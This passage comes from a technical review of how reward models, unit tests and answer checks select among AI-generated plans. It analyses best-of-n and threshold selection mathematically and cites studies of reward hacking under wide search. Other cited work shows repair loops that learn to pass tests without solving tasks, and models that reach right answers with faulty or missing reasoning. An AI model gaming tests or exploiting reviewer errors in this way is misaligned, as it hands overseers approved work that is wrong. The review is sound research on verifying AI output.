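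This expression doesn't depend on n, because with first-approved selection a wider search only lowers the chance that no plan passes. The distribution moves further only if the reviewer approves a smaller share of plans.

A reviewer who approves 10% of plans therefore shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Taking the best of 26 plans shifts it by about the same amount (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this subsection). The two methods can still have different error rates because they select different mixes of scores. The threshold gives equal weight to all plans in the top tenth of scores, while best-of-26 takes 23% of its winners from the top 1% and 6.5% from below the top tenth.

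Which method is safer depends on where the bad plans are in the order of scores:

| Bad plans | First approved plan, 10% pass | Best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| all plans below the 95th percentile of scores | 50% bad | 26% bad |
| only the top 1% of scores | 10% bad | 23% bad |

In the first row, the score is accurate but the threshold is too low, and picking the highest-scoring of 26 plans compensates for this. In the second row, the reviewer is right about nearly every plan but greatly overrates a few, and best-of-26 selection turns these up more often. The KL divergence is the same in all four cases.

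The second row also shows the worst case for both methods when 1% of plans are bad. If a share ε of plans is bad, the error under a threshold can't exceed ε/a, because approval makes a plan at most 1/a times as likely. Best-of-n can pick a bad plan only if it draws at least one, so its error can't exceed 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, the limit is 10% for the threshold and 23% for best-of-n. Widening the search to a thousand plans raises the best-of-n limit to nearly 100% but leaves the threshold limit at 10%.

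The χ² divergence, which averages the ratio rather than its logarithm, gives more weight to plans that selection makes much more common. It equals 1/a − 1 for a threshold and n²/(2n − 1) − 1 for best-of-n, so it is 9 for the 10% threshold and 12.3 for best-of-26. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share κ of plans is bad before a selection step, that step can change the share by at most √(χ² · κ(1 − κ)). This bound is loose, since for the threshold in the second row it allows an error of 31%, three times the real maximum, but it does guarantee a limit on the error rate.

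### Later work on best-of-n with imperfect reward models

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring a top-pick error directly. It uses mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, where a program can check the final answer. The true reward is therefore 1 or 0, and its average over the picks is their accuracy. The top-pick error is one minus that accuracy, which requires no assumption about spread or shape.

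They combined three planners of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question they generated 4,096 answers and simulated searches from n = 1 to n = 1,024 by resampling from this pool. As the search widened, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. A wider search can therefore raise the error rate, not just lower the average gold score of a simulated judge, and this can happen within about a thousand candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes such reversals to wrong answers outnumbering right ones among the answers with the very highest scores.

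These error rates cover every pick, including those that a reviewer with a threshold would have rejected. They don't count right answers reached by faulty reasoning as errors.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to Gao and colleagues' original design. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

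The average gold score fell more with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. With some proxies it fell from the start, so the best search width was n = 1. In other runs it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, a pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". Gao and colleagues' formula, with positive α and β, can't produce either pattern, because the score it predicts always rises before it falls.

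Khalaf and colleagues also claim a theorem that for any bounded true reward, the average true value under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Since the true reward can be 1 or 0, the theorem would also cover error rates. That would be very useful for planning a search, because an analyst who saw the error start to rise would know that it would never fall again as n grew.

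The theorem seems too strong as stated. Suppose a planner's plans are good if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The top-pick error is then 60% at n = 1, 39% at n = 3, 95% at n = 45 and 37% at n = 1,000 (own arithmetic), so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on another theorem about a fixed function, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if the average true value changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises. Without evidence for that, a trial that stops soon after the first change of direction can't show what happens in a much wider search.

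They do report a rate for one experiment, in which they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately corrupted the proxy so that, among the highest-scoring summaries, better ones got lower scores. They plotted how often the best-of-n pick's true score exceeded that of a randomly chosen summary by at least 10%. This probability rose with n and then collapsed. Because they built the error into the proxy, the result shows how such an error affects the success rate, but not how often real reward models have one.

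Because this rate compares the pick with a random summary, it also differs from the share of picks that are good. A related measure, the win rate, is the probability that the pick beats an ordinary answer from the same planner. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking when measured by win rate, and proposes a variant that provably removes the problem but may be too conservative in practice. A high win rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. If 99% of a planner's plans are bad, a pick at the 98th percentile of true value beats 98% of ordinary plans and is still bad.

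Theoretical work explains why a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in a wide search. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct problems in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about 0.17 · √n · ε. Regret is the amount by which the expected true reward of the picks falls short of the best achievable, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary outputs. Their proof uses an output that the planner produces with a probability of at least 3/n, so that n draws include it at least once more than 95% of the time. An output with a probability of 3/n can have an error of ε√(n/3) without raising the root-mean-square error above ε (own arithmetic), so the single error that a good average can conceal grows with n.

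If the true reward is always 1 or 0 and the best achievable policy never picks a bad plan, the average regret equals the top-pick error. The bound describes deliberately difficult problems, so it shows how bad best-of-n can get rather than its typical performance.

Several of these papers also study less aggressive ways to select. Hsu and colleagues tested a method from Huang and colleagues that weights candidates in proportion to their scores instead of always taking the top one. Its accuracy didn't fall at large n, but it stopped improving early and missed some of the gains that a good reward model makes possible. Hsu and colleagues' own method estimates how the scores for each prompt are distributed near the top and selects more or less aggressively accordingly. In most of their tests, it reached a higher peak accuracy than the proportional method and also avoided a decline at large n.

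*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a smoothed best-of-n, which draws the winner at random with weights that grow exponentially with the score. If the strength of the weighting is fixed, the distribution of winners approaches a limit as n grows. The KL divergence between the limit and the distribution at a given n is at most log(1 + C/n), where C is large if the limit concentrates on outputs that the planner rarely produces.

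This makes the error rate level off as well. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by KL divergence, the error rate is within √(½ log(1 + C/n)) of its limit. For C = 10, this bound is 7 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 2 points at n = 10,000 (own arithmetic). The limit may still be high, since it depends on the reviewer's mistakes and the strength of the weighting. Khalaf and colleagues observed similar behaviour in experiments where smoothed selection, with a well-chosen strength, reached the peak gold score of best-of-n and then stayed almost flat.

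In their main results, Khalaf and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues don't plot the distribution of gold scores among the picked answers. Gao and colleagues also plot only averages, and the only individual gold scores in their paper are for the riddle about the holes. The published curves on gold reward models therefore lack the spread that the conversion needs. But the underlying data exist for the AlpacaRM experiment. Its answers come from a dataset by Coste and colleagues that includes a gold score for each answer, and Khalaf and colleagues added the proxy scores. Given a defensible cutoff on the AlpacaRM scale, someone could use the pool formula to calculate the error rate at every search width up to 12,600, with or without an approval threshold.

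## Taking the first plan that passes: unit tests as reviewer

Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs and compare its output with the expected results. A test suite usually gives only a pass or a fail, so a planner can't look for the highest-scoring program. It can keep writing programs until one passes, which is first-approved selection. Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how often the program that passes is wrong.

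### Resampling until the tests pass

The experiments use HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a limited set of tests for each. Other researchers later added many more tests to both and called the results HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to approve or reject each program, and counted an approved program as good if it also passed the extended tests. A wrong program that passes both sets of tests counts as good, so the real error rates may be higher than measured.

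The planners ranged from small open models, such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen, to GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing programs, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval task. They dropped tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They also dropped MBPP tasks on which every approved program from every model failed the extended tests, because they suspected those tests were faulty. That left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

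Some of the wrong programs that passed were nearly right. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen did this but also converted every number to an integer, and the original tests didn't catch this because they contained no decimals. Other programs mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated the probability that a program is correct, given that it passed the original tests. Averaged over tasks, this is the model's ceiling, the accuracy it would reach with unlimited attempts. The ceiling rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of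 the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

### On a single task, the bad share stays constant

The ceiling exists because extra attempts at a task don't make the approved program any more reliable. As before, an attempt passes with probability s = τp + f(1−p), where τp is the chance that it is good and passes. The planner goes ahead with attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k passes. The probability that this happens and the program is good is (1−s)ᵏ⁻¹ · τp. Adding up these probabilities for the first n attempts gives

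P(a good plan goes forward) = (τp/s) · (1 − (1−s)ⁿ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a planner that picks at random among all the programs that pass. The two rules are equivalent because the first program to pass, in a random order, is a random one of those that pass. The fraction τp/s is the precision, the probability that a plan is good given that it passed. The rest of the formula is the chance that anything passes within n attempts. Dividing by that chance removes n, which leaves

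selected-plan error = 1 − τp/s = f(1−p) / (τp + f(1−p))

This is the bad share among approvals for a single plan, whatever the number of attempts.

The proof assumes that attempts are independent once the task is fixed. This fails if the planner reads the error messages and repairs its program, since it may then learn to satisfy the tests without solving the task. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports counts from a system that redraws or repairs rejected programs until public tests accept one. Stricter final tests then rejected 25 of the 69 accepted programs from one small model and 11 of the 62 from another. So 36% of approvals were bad for the first model and 18% for the second, with false-positive rates of 39% and 16% (own arithmetic). Every program that the public tests had rejected also failed the final tests, so the system lost no good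 programs in this sample. The counts combine first answers with later ones, so they don't show whether the error rose with the number of attempts.

### Over many tasks, later approvals come from harder ones

Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that the bad share rises with the number of attempts, K. This surprised them at first, because the planner samples each attempt independently of earlier failures. The rise comes from the mix of tasks, most of which were either easy or hard for a given model. The planner gets a program approved on the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a wider search mostly adds approvals on the hard ones, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

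Suppose half of the tasks are easy, half are hard, and all good plans pass. On easy tasks, 90% of the plans are good and 10% of the bad ones pass. On hard tasks, 0.1% of the plans are good and 2% of the bad ones pass. The table shows the outcomes for all tasks under first-approved selection. The figures here and in the rest of this subsection are my own calculations.

| Attempts per task (n) | Good plan goes forward | Bad plan goes forward | Nothing passes | Bad share of approvals |
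|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.5% | 53.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| 100 | 52% | 42% | 6% | 45% |
| no limit | 52% | 48% | 0% | 48% |

At every n, 1.1% of approved plans are bad on easy tasks and 95% are bad on hard tasks. The share of approvals that come from hard tasks rises from 2% at n = 1 to 16% at n = 10 and 47% at n = 100. The reviewer passes 10% of bad plans on easy tasks and only 2% on hard tasks, but good plans are so rare there that about twenty bad plans pass for every good one.

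For any set of tasks, let bₜ be the bad share among approvals on task t and sₜ the chance that a single attempt at it passes. The selected-plan error over all tasks is then

Σ bₜ · wₜ / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = 1 − (1−sₜ)ⁿ

The weight wₜ is the chance that the task has an approved plan after n attempts. At n = 1, tasks whose plans pass easily dominate the average. As n grows, the weights become more equal, and the error approaches the unweighted average of bₜ over all tasks where some plan can pass. That average is one minus the accuracy ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues plotted.

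The share of approved plans that are bad rises with n when the tasks with the lowest pass rates also have the highest bad shares. This happens when the tests are equally good on every task, because a shortage of good plans causes both the low pass rate and the high bad share. The bad share can also fall. If the reviewer in the example never passed a bad plan on a hard task, all the late approvals would be good, and the bad share would fall from 1.1% at n = 1 toward 0.55% as n grows.

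*Mining or Synthesis?* describes the same effect in data for training mathematical models. In its theory, the probability that a passing solution is wrong depends on the model's ability and the checker's defect rate, not on the number of samples. But with more samples, a very hard problem is more likely to yield at least one passing solution, so more wrong solutions to hard problems enter the training data.

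Problems often differ greatly in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have yielded at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The number of attempts a plan needed is therefore a warning sign that is easy to record. In the two-type example, a plan approved on the first attempt is bad 3% of the time. This rises to 20% for plans first approved on the second attempt, 70% on the third, and 92% on the fourth. The bad share over all approvals doesn't show this rise because it includes the many reliable approvals from the first attempt. It is only 16% at n = 10, although almost every plan first approved on the tenth attempt is bad.

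The rise was steep for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. One possibility is that a strong model finishes nearly all the tasks it can do within an attempt or two, so almost all its later approvals are for tasks beyond its ability. A weaker model may still be solving moderately difficult tasks on its twentieth attempt.

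In a narrow search, a simple bound limits how often a bad plan goes forward. This can happen only if at least one bad plan passes, and the probability of that in n attempts is at most n times the chance that a single plan is bad and passes. In the example, that chance averages 1.5% over the two types of task, so after ten attempts a bad plan goes forward on at most 15% of tasks; the actual figure is 10%. At n = 100 the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Iyengar uses the same reasoning to show that the reviewer's false positives do little harm in a small search.

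### How many attempts are worth making

Whether the extra approvals are worth having depends on how much harm a bad one does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct approved program a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If nothing passed, the reward was 0. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, shuffled the order 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every K up to 200. They set no penalty for computation, so only the wrong programs counted against a longer search.

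When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best K was 5 or fewer for all four models. At a high enough penalty, the best K was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The best K was much larger for models whose bad share rose slowly, especially when the penalty was small. For GPT-4o, the reward hardly changed with K because its first attempt solved most of the tasks it could solve at all.

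The best number of attempts follows from a break-even rule. Let C be the cost of a bad approval relative to the benefit of a good one, and let b be the bad share among the approvals that the next attempt would add. Each new approval is worth (1−b) − C·b on average, which is positive if

b < 1/(1+C)

The break-even bad share is 50% for C = 1, 20% for C = 4 and 11% for C = 8. In the two-type example, 20% of the approvals added by the second attempt are bad, as are 70% of those added by the third. The best n is therefore 2 for C = 1 and 1 for C = 8. If C is above 30, even the first attempt is a net loss on average (own arithmetic).

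Stroebl and colleagues' appendix gives a similar model with values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model treats 58% of tasks as easy and 42% as hard, and 87% of programs are correct on easy tasks, compared with 13% on hard ones. On both types, a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. The share of new approvals that are bad is then 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second, 58% on the third and 62% on the fourth. So the best K is 2 for C = 1, 1 for C = 2, and 0 once C exceeds about 5 (own arithmetic). When Stroebl and colleagues ran this model with values for each of their planners, the best K at C = 10 was zero for almost all of them.

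They have no evidence on how large C is in practice. It could be very high where a bug opens a security hole, and low where a programmer will read the code anyway. Wrong programs that passed the tests also followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, so accepting them may do harm beyond the bugs.

In Iyengar's analysis, by contrast, more attempts never lower the share of tasks on which a correct plan goes forward. This measure counts a bad approval and no approval as equal failures. In the two-type example, the share of tasks with a correct plan going forward rises from 45% to 52% as the search widens, while the share with a bad approval rises from 1.5% to 48%.

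The choice of measure affects how a planner should allocate its attempts. Iyengar simulated a policy that stops work on a task at the first approval and moves the unused attempts to unresolved tasks. On a set of competitive-programming problems, a version that also re-plans which model to use raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. But approvals are least reliable on the unresolved tasks, so with a high C the same policy could do harm. Iyengar notes that the policy does not account for the risk that a false approval ends work on a task.

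### Do weaker planners produce more false positives?

Two of these findings seem to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to produce false positives. Iyengar presents his result as a replication of theirs, but using the programs they released, he finds that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between false-positive rate and single-attempt accuracy is 0.97.

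The two papers use the same name for different rates. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of approved programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports f, the chance that a wrong program passes. Both findings can be true because weak models write wrong programs far more often than strong ones do.

Suppose that 10% of a weak model's programs are good and 85% of a strong model's are, and that f, the chance that a bad program passes, takes Iyengar's lowest value for the weak model and highest value for the strong one. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 bad ones, of which about 14 pass, along with the 100 good ones. The strong model writes 150 bad ones, of which about 47 pass, along with the 850 good ones. Bad programs therefore make up 12% of the weak model's approved programs and 5% of the strong model's (own arithmetic), even though the strong model's bad programs are twenty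 times as likely to pass. In general, a better planner has a smaller share of bad plans among its approved ones as long as the odds that its plans are good grow faster than f.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. Iyengar's figures make this less likely, since the tests catch more than 98% of the weakest model's wrong programs. Approvals of that model's programs are unreliable mainly because it writes so few good ones.

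*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) offers a reason why f is so low for weak models. Wrong programs from two small Qwen models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) tended to fail broadly rather than on particular edge cases, so almost any test caught them. A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct, so only a test of the right edge case will reject them.

A strong planner can therefore become less reliable on harder tasks. If only 10% of the strong model's programs were good and f stayed at 31%, about 74% of its approved programs would be bad, compared with 12% for the weak model at the same success rate (own arithmetic). It is an open question whether f would stay at 31%. Iyengar advises measuring the reviewer's error rates again whenever the planner changes. People can also adjust the threshold of a scored reviewer, but pass/fail tests have no threshold.

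Better tests lower f directly. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examines repairs to faulty programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The contests' own tests are designed to catch wrong solutions, and LiveCodeBench adds adversarial ones. Experts reviewed all 216 repairs that passed but differed from the reference solution, and rejected 4, or 1.85%. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is a bad share among approvals. The planners included recent models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which may write good repairs more often than small models write good programs. The low bad share may therefore be due as much to the planners as to the tests.

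### When the check sees only the final answer

Mathematics benchmarks often use an even narrower check, which compares the final number with the known answer and ignores the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families on problems ranging from high-school competition to Olympiad level. People then checked the reasoning in the solutions with the right final answer.

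With up to 256 solutions per problem, accuracy generally rose with the number sampled, both by the automatic check and by human reading. The gap between the two persisted at every sample size. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling more solutions does not alleviate the problem, but a persistent gap does not determine whether the share of passing solutions that are bad rises or falls. If the automatic accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap stays at 10 points, that share falls from 25% to 17% (own arithmetic). In most of these experiments, a reward model also chose the solution before the check graded it, so the constant-precision result does not apply to them.

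Two other findings fit the task-mixture effect more closely. For the largest Qwen model, the bad share was higher on harder benchmarks, and substantially higher under pass@N than under best-of-n. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions has the right final answer, so a planner that samples until the answer check passes gets credit for the problem. By the automatic check, pass@N solved many more problems than best-of-n, but the gap was much smaller after people read the reasoning. This suggests that many of the extra problems counted as solved under pass@N were not soundly solved.

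A plan can pass through a lucky guess, with no valid reasoning behind it. Answers in the AIME competition, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a planner that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts (own arithmetic).

More capable models were not always more reliable. The smallest Qwen model, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower bad share on AIME than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The Llama model more often skipped steps or made logical errors. In one example, it described in seven steps how it would solve a problem, did none of the calculations and then gave the right answer. Other models, even GPT-4o, were poor at detecting such faults. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 and did not test those that reason at length before answering, so newer planners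 and reviewers may do better.

Whether these solutions count as bad depends on the cutoff. For somebody who only needs the final answer, faulty reasoning does no harm, so the bad share is zero. For a teacher, or a developer who trains a new model on the approved solutions, a right answer with faulty reasoning is a bad plan, and an answer check cannot detect it however many solutions the planner samples.

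## Stricter thresholds and additional judges

On a single task, widening the search doesn't change the share of approved plans that are bad, but a higher approval threshold or additional judges can. A reviewer who gives scores, unlike a test suite, can raise the threshold, and several judges can decide by majority vote.

Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by f/τ, so a change to the review makes approved plans safer only if it lowers this ratio. Lowering f doesn't help if τ falls in the same proportion. For example, if a reviewer starts to reject at random half of the plans they would have approved, f and τ both halve, and the share of approved plans that are bad stays the same.

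### The price of a higher threshold

Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, study a planner that keeps answering the same question until an answer scores at or above the threshold. They call this rejection sampling. It is first-approved selection with no limit on attempts. The average number of attempts is one divided by the approval rate:

C = 1 / (τp + f(1−p))

The share of approved answers that are good is then C·p·τ. At a low threshold almost every good answer passes, so τ is close to 1 and the share is about C·p. If 10% of answers are good, a threshold that doubles the average number of attempts raises the share to about 20%. The share grows in proportion to C only while the threshold rejects only bad answers.

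For example, suppose a good plan's score has the same distribution as the highest score among ten bad plans. Then τ = 1 − (1−f)¹⁰, and the table shows what happens as the threshold rises. The arithmetic here and in the rest of this section is my own unless I name a source.

| Bad plans that pass (f) | Good plans that pass (τ) | Attempts, half of plans good | Bad share, half good | Attempts, a tenth good | Bad share, a tenth good |
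|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.3 | 33% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 10% | 65% | 2.7 | 13% | 6.4 | 58% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 19 | 9.5% | 54 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 183 | 9.1% | 528 | 47% |

When half of the plans are good, cutting f from 100% to 10% lowers the bad share from 50% to 13% and adds fewer than two attempts on average. Cutting f further to 0.1% raises the average from about 3 attempts to 183 but lowers the bad share only to 9.1%. If the planner has to stop after 100 attempts, an f of 0.1% also leaves 58% of these tasks without an approved plan.

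A strict threshold is therefore a poor choice for a planner with few attempts if rejecting everything counts as a failure. Iyengar examined this for a coding agent that tried to fix 492 real software issues while a language model reviewed its patches. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other patch to submit. Iyengar's allocation method, which had learned from a small labelled sample, used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. The share of issues resolved doesn't show how the threshold changed the share of approved patches that were bad.

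A threshold that suits one planner may also be too lenient for another. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each planner so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores overall, and the separate thresholds corrected for this.

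### The limit set by the slope of the ROC curve

The bad shares in the table approach limits of about 9% and 47%, and no threshold in this example can push them lower. To see why, we can divide the top and bottom of the Bayes formula by f:

bad share among approvals = (1−p) / (p·τ/f + 1−p)

As the threshold rises, f and τ both shrink towards zero, and the point (f, τ) slides down the ROC curve towards the origin. The ratio τ/f then approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. If we call this slope L, the bad share approaches

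(1−p) / (pL + 1−p)

Dorner and colleagues prove this for any ROC curve that starts at the origin and is smooth near it. In the example, L is 10, so the limit is 1/11 (9%) if half of all plans are good and 0.9/1.9 (47%) if a tenth are.

The slope L is the ratio of how often good plans reach the very highest scores to how often bad plans do. Even the best possible score multiplies the odds that a plan is good by only L. To bring the share of approved plans that are bad down to 1%, a reviewer needs a slope of 99 if half of all plans are good and 891 if a tenth are.

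The slope also explains the differences between the noise models discussed earlier. In the example where plans are worth 1 or −1, the slope is infinite for normal errors, about 7.4 for Laplace errors and 1 for Student's t errors.

The limit is a floor only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. This holds when a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of a good plan as a lower one. On a concave curve, τ/f is largest at the origin, and Dorner and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never makes approved answers less accurate. The Student's t curve isn't concave, and its bad share falls from 20% at a threshold of 0 to 12% at 1.5, then rises to 36% at 10, so a moderate threshold is much safer than a strict one.

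Many reviewers give only a few different scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The strictest usable threshold is then the top score, and L is the value of τ/f at that score. If 60% of good plans and 6% of bad ones get a 10, L is 10. The planner can make approval rarer still by randomly discarding some of the plans that scored 10, but this takes more attempts and doesn't change the share of approved plans that are bad.

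The limit also applies to each task separately. Suppose half of the tasks have 50% good plans and the other half have 10%. With a slope of 10 throughout, the average limit is 28%, and a planner approaches it if it keeps searching on every task until a plan passes.

### A threshold that no bad plan reaches

The exception is a threshold that some good plans reach and no bad plan does. The ROC curve then starts on the vertical axis above the origin, and the bad share at that threshold is zero. The number of attempts needed is also finite, averaging 1/(pτ), where p is the share of plans that are good and τ is the share of good plans that reach the threshold. If a reviewer approves only programs with a formal proof of correctness, and 1% of good programs come with one, the planner needs 200 attempts on average when half of its programs are good and 1,000 when a tenth are.

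It's hard to show from a sample that no bad plan can pass. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of N bad plans passes, f could still be as high as 3/N, with 95% confidence. Suppose half of the plans are good, and a reviewer approved 1% of the good plans and rejected all of 3,000 bad ones. f could still be 0.1%, which would make 9% of approvals bad. Showing that fewer than 1% of approvals are bad would take about 30,000 bad plans, all rejected.

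A proof checker avoids this problem because its low f rests on logic. But it guarantees only that the program meets its formal specification, and if the specification is careless, the program can still be a bad plan.

### Tests with Qwen and Llama verifiers

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas on MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The planners and reviewers were open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The reviewer reasoned through each answer step by step and gave it a score from 0 to 10. In most runs, it did this five times and the final score was the average.

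For a few questions, they generated and scored 1,000 answers each, estimated the reviewer's ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy at different thresholds. The predictions closely matched simulated searches. On a GSM8K question with Llama-3.2-3B as the planner, errors stayed below one percentage point even where the mismatch was easiest to see. But the simulations drew on the same 1,000 answers as the ROC curves, so the close match confirms the formula but doesn't show how well a curve predicts the outcome on new answers.

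On another GSM8K question, several reviewers gave almost the same accuracy when the threshold was low and the planner, Qwen3-1.7B, needed few attempts, but the accuracies diverged as the threshold rose. Every reviewer's ROC curve was nearly flat at the top right, because low thresholds rejected only wrong answers, but the curves had different slopes near the origin.

The same thing happened across all of GSM8K. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good reviewers when the search was small, but their accuracies differed noticeably once the planner could make more attempts. In these runs the planner stopped after 25 attempts, and a question with no approved answer counted as wrong. A gap between two reviewers' accuracies could therefore come from bad approvals or from missing ones.

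### Why a small search doesn't reveal the error of a large one

Dorner and colleagues prove that measuring the bad share at every threshold the planner can meet within B attempts on average usually does not determine how that share will change at stricter thresholds. A search of up to B attempts reveals the ROC curve only from some false-positive rate f(B) upwards. The bad share's limit as the threshold tightens depends on the part of the curve below f(B), where the measurements place almost no restriction on its shape.

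Their proof continues the curve in different ways. In the example where half of the plans are good, suppose the measurements stop at f = 10%, where 65% of good plans pass, 13% of approvals are bad and the planner needs 2.7 attempts. The curve could continue to the left in any of these ways:

| Continuation of the ROC curve | Concave? | Bad share as the threshold rises further |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero, so only bad plans score higher | no | rises to 100% |
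| Stays at 65%, so only good plans score higher | no | falls to 0%, at 3.1 attempts |
| Straight line to the origin | yes | stays at 13% |
| Keeps the slope it had at f = 10% and meets the vertical axis at 26% | yes | falls to 0%, at 7.6 attempts |
| The curve in the earlier table | yes | falls towards 9.1% |

All five reviewers would produce identical results in any trial averaging 2.7 attempts or fewer. The bad share at stricter thresholds could be anything unless the curve is concave, in which case it could stay at the measured 13% or fall as far as zero, but not rise. The proof for the concave case requires that accuracy was still improving at B. If accuracy had already levelled off, a concave curve could only continue in a straight line to the origin, and the bad share would never fall.

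This matters less if the threshold stays the same, because the share of approved plans that are bad on a single task then doesn't depend on the number of attempts. It becomes a problem when people use the larger search to be more selective. They may have seen the bad share fall from 50% to 13% with two extra attempts, and hope it will keep falling at that pace.

Extrapolation is safer if we assume the curve is concave, but that assumption covers scores higher than any in the trial. Dorner and colleagues found slight departures from concavity with Llama-3.2-3B as the reviewer. If a reviewer gave its highest scores to a rare kind of bad plan, the problem would not be visible until the threshold was strict enough to reject almost all other plans.

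The remedy is to measure the bad share at the threshold the planner will use. This takes many plans but few labels, since only the approved plans need checking. At the threshold that passes one plan in 183, the planner must generate about 18,300 plans to get 100 approvals, and experts then examine those 100. If 9 are bad, the 95% margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points.

### How much selection the planner's own output allows

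A higher threshold makes the planner rely on plans that it rarely produces. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe this in terms of coverage, which is how often the planner already generates the plans that selection favours. They measure how many times more likely selection has made each plan, average this factor over the plans that go forward, and require the average to stay below a cap β. They set this cap because a system can't be expected to deliver answers that its language model would practically never produce.

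With first-approved selection, this factor equals the average number of attempts per approved plan. A threshold that approves one plan in 183 therefore needs a cap of at least 183.

The cap limits even a perfect reviewer. Mukherjee and colleagues derive the highest possible share of good plans as

p + √(p(1−p)(β−1))

until this reaches 100%, which happens at β = 1/p. If a tenth of the plans are good and β is 2, at most 40% of the selected plans can be good, so at least 60% are bad however accurate the reviewer is. At β = 10 a perfect reviewer could remove all of the bad plans.

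They report sub-optimality, which is how far the share of good plans falls below the highest share the cap permits. When β is above 1/p, the best selection contains only good plans, and their formula for first-approved selection simplifies to the share of approved plans that are bad. When β is lower, sub-optimality and the bad share differ. When a tenth of plans are good and β = 2, a planner without review has a sub-optimality of 30 percentage points, although 90% of its plans are bad.

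Sub-optimality can increase as the cap loosens, because the best permitted selection improves more than an imperfect reviewer's selection does. Mukherjee and colleagues call this the transport regime. At higher β, a good enough reviewer can reduce the sub-optimality, which then levels off at a value that depends on the reviewer's errors.

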